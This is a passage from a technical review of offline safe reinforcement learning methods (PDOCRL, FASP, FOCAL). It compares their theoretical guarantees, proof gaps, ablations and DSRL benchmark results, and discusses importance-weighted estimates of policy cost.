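Requiring pessimistic estimates for all policies is demanding. Ko and colleagues propose an algorithm, PDOCRL, that needs the data to cover only one good policy.

Ordinary multiplier methods need further conditions because they also rely on cost estimates for the intermediate policies produced during training. The multiplier often starts low, so early policies favor reward over cost and may take actions that the data doesn't contain. Pessimism doesn't solve this, because a very pessimistic cost estimate can raise the multiplier even when the policy satisfies the constraint.

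PDOCRL chooses a policy π and weights w over the records, while an opposing player chooses a value function Q and multipliers λ. For a single cost between 0 and 1 and a fixed starting state s₀, the Lagrangian that it estimates from n records is

(1 − γ)Q(s₀,π) + (1/n) Σ w(s,a)[ r − λc + γQ(s′,π) − Q(s,a) ] + λ(1 − γ)d,

where Q(s,π) averages Q(s,a) over the policy's actions. The terms with Q test whether the weights match the behaviour of π. An action without records has no term in the sum, so the learner can't credit it with any reward. The policy is a variable in its own right, which avoids the imitation step that can fail in COptiDICE.

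The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The records are independent draws from one distribution.
- For the best safe policy, no weight w exceeds a known number C*.
- Some policy has slack φ in each constraint, measured on returns multiplied by 1 − γ.
- The class of weight functions contains the best policy's weights, and the class of value functions contains certain combinations of the reward and constraint values of *every* policy considered.

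The last requirement is strong, but weaker versions can fail. Ko and colleagues show this in a simpler version of the problem where the only available value function is the optimal one. Two states have the same optimal value, so this function can't be used to rule out weights that put all the later time in one of them and none in the other. The resulting policy is arbitrary in the state given no time and earns 5/8 instead of 1.

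Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, PDOCRL returns a policy with

(1 − γ)J_R(π) ≥ (1 − γ)J_R(π*) − ε  and  (1 − γ)J_C(π) ≤ (1 − γ)d + ε,

where π* is the best safe policy. Up to logarithmic factors, ε is proportional to C*·√(log(N/δ)/n), where N is the number of constraints times the sizes of the three function classes. The required number of records is therefore of order 1/ε². Halving ε takes four times as much data, and so does keeping ε fixed when C* doubles. As stated, the bound shows neither φ nor γ, although the same paper's bound for problems without constraints contains the factor 1/(1 − γ).

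The returned policy may be slightly unsafe. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, its cost return can exceed d by 1. Lowering the limit to compensate for ε works only if the tighter limit still leaves slack and the data covers the best policy under it. The output is also chosen at random from all the policies produced in training, so any single draw may far exceed d.

The coverage assumption is hard to check because it concerns a policy that nobody knows yet. In the river example, C* is finite if the ford is dangerous and infinite if it is harmless, and the dataset can't show whether the ford is dangerous.

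### Testing FASP's version of the failure penalty

FASP also makes reward estimates pessimistic. For each recorded step, Tao and colleagues take the largest discounted cost in the next few steps and label the step unsafe if this is above a threshold. A classifier learns these labels. A generative model then produces further state-action pairs, and FASP flags those that the classifier rejects or that look unlike the data. While training the reward critic, it caps the average value of the flagged pairs at ε_rew, with

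ε_rew < r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ.

This is the earlier bound on the per-step penalty, with ε_rew in place of −C. But −C was a reward that the agent received at every step after failing, while ε_rew caps a critic value, which is already a discounted total. The published proof sums ε_rew as if the agent received it at every step.

If γ = 0.99 and H = 14, then γᴴ is about 0.869, and with rewards between −1 and 0 the formula allows ε_rew = −1.2. But a safe action can have a value as low as −100, because the agent may receive a reward of −1 at every step. An unsafe action with a value of −1.2 would then be preferred to the safe one, contrary to the proposition.

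With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula allows ε_rew = −0.16. This is low enough if the cap applies to every unsafe action, because no safe action is worth less than 0. But if FASP flags only the failure itself and misses the lost states before it, the agent can first collect 14 rewards of 1. Entering a lost state can then be worth up to 13.1 − 0.869 × 0.16, or about 13, which is more than a safe action worth 0. To prevent this, the cap has to be below −15.1, which is the published bound divided by 1 − γ.

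FASP's reward penalty is a heuristic. Even with the right number, its cap would not guarantee safety, because it applies to the average value of the flagged pairs. For example, two equally common flagged pairs with values of 10 and −12 have an average of −1. A valid version would cap the value of every unsafe pair below r_min/(1 − γ), ensure that the classifier misses none of them, and keep the estimates of safe actions above that level.

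It can still work well in practice. Tao and colleagues varied how many future steps the labels cover. The table shows normalised reward, followed by cost as a fraction of the limit.

| Steps ahead | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
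| 24 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Looking one step ahead exceeded the limit on all three tasks, as expected when mistakes take several steps to cause a violation. Looking too far ahead lost most of the reward on two tasks. The main experiments use 14 steps. A designer without a simulator couldn't measure these effects and would have to choose the number of steps from knowledge of the system.

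### FOCAL near the constraint boundary

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, trains a hazard critic to predict the worst violation that will follow an action, with a value of 0 or less meaning no violation. It adjusts the policy towards higher estimated reward in states that look viable and towards lower estimated hazard in other states, staying close to the recorded action in both cases. When deployed, the agent generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with positive estimated hazard and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard.

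The paper proves a bound on how far training moves the target action from the recorded one, which also bounds the target's *estimated* hazard. The bound doesn't cover the true hazard or the actions the agent generates after training. Keswani and colleagues say that FOCAL doesn't guarantee safety in each state.

Of the steps followed by a violation later in the episode, the hazard critic had rated the chosen action as safe in 12.5% on CarCircle, 22.1% on AntCircle and 25.7% on DroneRun. Some of these errors may be due to later actions, but the critic is clearly not a reliable upper bound. FOCAL can still meet its limits because they apply to average cost and allow some violations.

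Another test used only the 20% of runs with the lowest total cost, so the data contained fewer examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

| Task | Average cost of retained runs | Reward, all data | Reward, retained runs | Cost, retained runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 18.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.8 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

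FOCAL stayed safe on all three tasks but lost much of its reward on two of them, which is how a cautious method should respond to weaker evidence. The test was fairly mild, though, because the retained runs had average costs above the limit of 10 and so still contained many violations. When Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data, the related method FISOR exceeded the limit on most tasks, and FOCAL's test doesn't show that it would do better.

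The dataset also shrank by 80%, which could itself reduce the reward. In a separate test, FOCAL learned from a quarter of the runs, chosen without regard to cost, and met the cost limit on all four tasks. On HalfCheetah its reward was 0.90, slightly lower than with the low-cost runs. On DroneCircle its cost rose from zero to 0.53 of the limit.

### Benchmark scores and statistical guarantees

FASP, PDOCRL and FOCAL all have results on six of the same tasks in the DSRL benchmark. The table again shows normalised reward, and cost as a fraction of the limit.

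| Task | PDOCRL | FASP | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.10 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.76 |
| BallCircle | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.71 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | −0.26 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.00 |

All three methods met the limit on average on every task here. FASP did so on all nine of its tasks, and PDOCRL did so on all eight of its own. PDOCRL has by far the strongest theory but often the lowest reward. On DroneCircle, its reward was lower than that of any recorded run. Its cost on DroneRun had a standard deviation of 1.01, so some of its runs must have exceeded the limit.

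The comparison is rough because the groups used different settings. Ko and colleagues average over three cost limits, while Keswani and colleagues use a single strict one. Even for the same method, reported costs vary widely. On AntRun, Tao and colleagues report a cost of 2.31 times the limit for FISOR, whereas Keswani and colleagues report 0.03.

In one experiment, Ko and colleagues replaced PDOCRL's direct policy search with a version that first learns the weights and then derives a policy from them. Average reward over eight tasks fell from 0.30 to −0.22, average cost rose from 0.30 to 1.96 times the limit, and the new version exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks. This supports searching for the policy directly, but it doesn't confirm the sample bound, which relies on assumptions about function classes that nobody has shown these networks to satisfy.

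The number of test runs also limits what a benchmark score can establish. A policy that incurs no cost in 20 test episodes could still incur a cost in up to 14% of all episodes, at 95% confidence.

A designer can sometimes get a statistical guarantee for a policy trained by any of these methods by setting aside some recorded runs before training. The designer multiplies each run's cost by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the original policy would have. The average of these weighted costs is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's cost return if the original policy had a positive probability of choosing every action that the new one uses. Adding a confidence margin makes the estimate pessimistic. Because training didn't use these runs, the margin has to hold for only one policy instead of millions.

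The designer must know the original policy's probabilities, and the two policies must be similar. Suppose the new policy makes no action more than 10% more likely than the original did. Over ten steps, a run's weight can reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If no run costs more than 10, reducing the margin to 0.2 at 95% confidence takes about 25,000 runs. Over 100 steps, the weight can reach almost 14,000, and the same calculation gives about 700 billion runs.
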